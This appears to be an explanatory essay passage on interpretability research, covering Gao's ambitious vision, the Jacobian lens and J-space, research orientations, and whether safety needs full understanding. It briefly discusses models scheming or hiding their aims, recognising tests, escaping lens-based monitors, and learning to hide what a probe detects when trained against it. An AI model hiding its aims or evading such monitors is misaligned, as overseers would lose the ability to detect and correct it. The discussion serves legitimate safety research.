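Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, made his personal case for complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. He compares working without and with such understanding to two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer can print a few values at a time and slowly piece together a picture, which may be wrong, or use a debugger, which shows the program's internal state and quickly exposes false assumptions. Gao thinks a similar view of a model would matter most when its behaviour fits several explanations, for example when it might be *scheming*, or hiding its real aims.

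His other argument concerns future models, which may be very different from today's. Someone who knows why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working than someone who found by trial and error that it works and so has no warning of when it will fail.

Gao disagrees that ambitious research lacks good measures of progress, since researchers can already test their descriptions of features and the faithfulness of their circuits. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which shows how far the research has to go. Gao sees the scores as room to improve, with weaker tests as steps on the way.

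As evidence of progress, Gao compares the indirect object circuit, which has 26 attention heads, with circuits in weight-sparse models. The sparse circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. He acknowledges that the comparison is uneven because his team trained the sparse models to be readable. He hopes for a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, and expects researchers to learn from it how to make the next one.

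### What full understanding could mean

Gao acknowledges that nobody has a flawless definition of full understanding, and one reader of his essay argued that every plausible definition fails. If full understanding means being able to answer any question about a model, a person would need to know every detail the model has learned from the world.

A weaker version would let the person look up the details for one question at a time. But to be certain of the answer, they would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that overturns it, which again requires all the detail. A still weaker version requires answers to be well supported but not certain. Even such answers are hard to get when other parts of a model compensate for a removed one, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. By this point, the reader saw little difference between the ambitious aim and the pragmatic one.

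The objection is convincing against the goal of complete certainty about a large model. It does not apply to the smaller goal of an interpretable GPT-1, which researchers could reach or fail to reach. They have already come close to fully explaining networks that do modular addition. It is still unknown how much harder the problem becomes as networks get larger. Gross and colleagues' proofs suggest that the difficulty may grow quickly, since small unexplained errors compound even within one layer.

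Another reader suggested that researchers might explain a model separately on each kind of input without ever finding one explanation that covers them all. Rai and colleagues found circuits that often failed to transfer between variants of one task, which is at least consistent with this possibility.

### Whether it can come in time

The ambitious side made the case for hurrying. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people cannot stop AI's progress but can steer it, and he called for more interpretability research. AI Frontiers reported that he hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The DeepMind team particularly values work that pays off in two to five years, because AGI might arrive that soon and a method that takes ten years would then be too late.

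One supporter of Gao's position replied that AGI may take longer and that AI systems may do much of the research. AI agents already help label neurons, but explaining how the parts combine is harder.

Anthropic had been the best-known supporter of the long route. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the company's research as laying a foundation, beginning with superposition, for larger aims later. On 3 December 2026, its interpretability team announced that it would no longer aim to decompose models fully and would concentrate on safety work that could have an effect within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that models' written reasoning was revealing less. Developers rely partly on that reasoning to see what a model is doing, so they will need other methods.

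The new priorities bring Anthropic close to DeepMind's position. They reflect a judgement about time and do not show that full decomposition is impossible, but they mean that fewer people at the largest companies will work on it.

### Reading a model's state with the Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *Jacobian lens* reads part of a model's state without tracing a circuit. According to *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026), Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced it on 6 July 2026.

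An older tool, the *logit lens*, takes the residual stream in the middle of a model and converts it into logits with the unembedding matrix W_U, as if no layers remained. This can mislead, because later layers may transform the stream before the model uses it. The Jacobian lens estimates what those layers will do to the stream before converting it.

A *Jacobian* is a table of rates of change. Here, it records how much each number in the final stream changes when a number in an earlier layer changes slightly. *jspace-lenses*, an open replication for two smaller models, defines the lens as follows, where h(ℓ, t) is the stream at layer ℓ and position t:

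J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over many prompts and all positions t′ ≥ t

readout = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ, t)))

The average includes later positions, so the lens picks up the next word as well as words the model is inclined to use at some later point. The replication used 1,000 prompts for each model. Once someone has computed J for a layer, reading an activation takes little more than a matrix multiplication.

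Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "web" and the second as the score for "spider". Halfway through the model, the stream is (3, 1), so the logit lens gives "web". If the later layers on average double the second number and then swap the two, the Jacobian lens turns (3, 1) into (2, 3) and gives "spider". In this example, the norm step rescales both numbers without changing which is larger.

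Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* uses a similar example. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the open model Qwen correctly answers eight without writing out any reasoning. To do this, it presumably has to represent the concept of a spider, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The lens is designed to find such unwritten steps.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the words it finds form a *global workspace*. The term comes from a theory in which a small amount of information in the brain becomes available to many processes at once, and people can report it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note several close similarities with the human workspace. The representations lie in a band of layers in the middle of the model, which the Anthropic team calls *J-space*.

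*J-Space* describes an experiment that supports the idea but also shows a limit. Intervening on these representations disrupted the model's ability to report that a text was in Spanish and to reason flexibly with that fact, but not its automatic processing of the language. The model therefore seems to use the same fact in at least two ways, and the lens covers only one of them. A monitor built on the lens could miss a harmful behavior that ran automatically, without entering the workspace.

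Another limit is that the lens outputs only tokens, so it may miss a concept that has no short name. Because J is an average over many prompts, it may not match what the later layers do on a particular one. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, cautions that J-space is only hoped to approximate the model's real internal space and may differ from it.

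Some positions also produce very noisy rates of change that distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) developed a version called the J++ lens to deal with this. It groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. In their tests, it found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

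The Jacobian lens shows what a model is disposed to talk about, but not how the model arrived at the idea or how it will use it. An attribution graph is meant to show those connections, but it takes much more work per prompt.

### Six orientations and their costs

Barez and colleagues divide the field into six orientations, of which the pragmatic and ambitious ones are only two. The evidence from earlier work suggests what each gives up:

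| Orientation | Aim | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve safety problems, measured by proxy tasks | Discoveries with no use yet, and knowledge of why a method works |
| Ambitious | Explain a model's mechanisms completely | Speed, and for now the largest models |
| Developmental | Describe how models learn | Models without saved training checkpoints |
| Across time | Find the causes of a model's behaviour | Detail about how the finished model computes it |
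| Introspective | Have models interpret themselves | Independence, since the account comes from the system under study |
| Automated | Use AI to scale up discovery | Close human checking of each result |

The orientations can be combined. A developer might use a probe to monitor a model and run a slower study to find out what the probe responds to. The hardest trade-off is between speed and independence. If AI systems produce most of the explanations of AI systems, researchers could cover far more of a model, but they would need a way to detect explanations that are fluent but false.

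### Whether safety needs it

Some safety tasks do not need a full explanation. A linear probe that detects harmful requests with a score of 0.999 is useful even if nobody knows how the model represents harm. Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, moved away from full reverse engineering partly for this reason. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he discussed the more modest hope that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help people "muddle through" if they combined interpretability with other safeguards.

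The tests of Sonnet 4.5 are less clear. The DeepMind team says the main difficulty in steering against test awareness is showing that a change comes from the model no longer recognising a test rather than from side effects of the intervention. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents a form of "controlled damage". Anthropic's researchers made a valuable finding, that the original 0% could not be trusted, but they would need to understand more about what the subtraction did to know whether 8% is the right figure.

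Partial methods may also stop working once developers rely on them, because training a model to avoid setting off a probe may teach it to hide what the probe detects. One of Gao's supporters argued that deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause of a problem instead of suppressing its signal. Deeper understanding might also be harder to evade, though this is untested.

Completeness matters most to a developer who wants to show that a model has no dangerous mechanism, since any unexplained part could contain one. Neither the pragmatic nor the ambitious approach has yet made it possible to show this for any ordinary language model.
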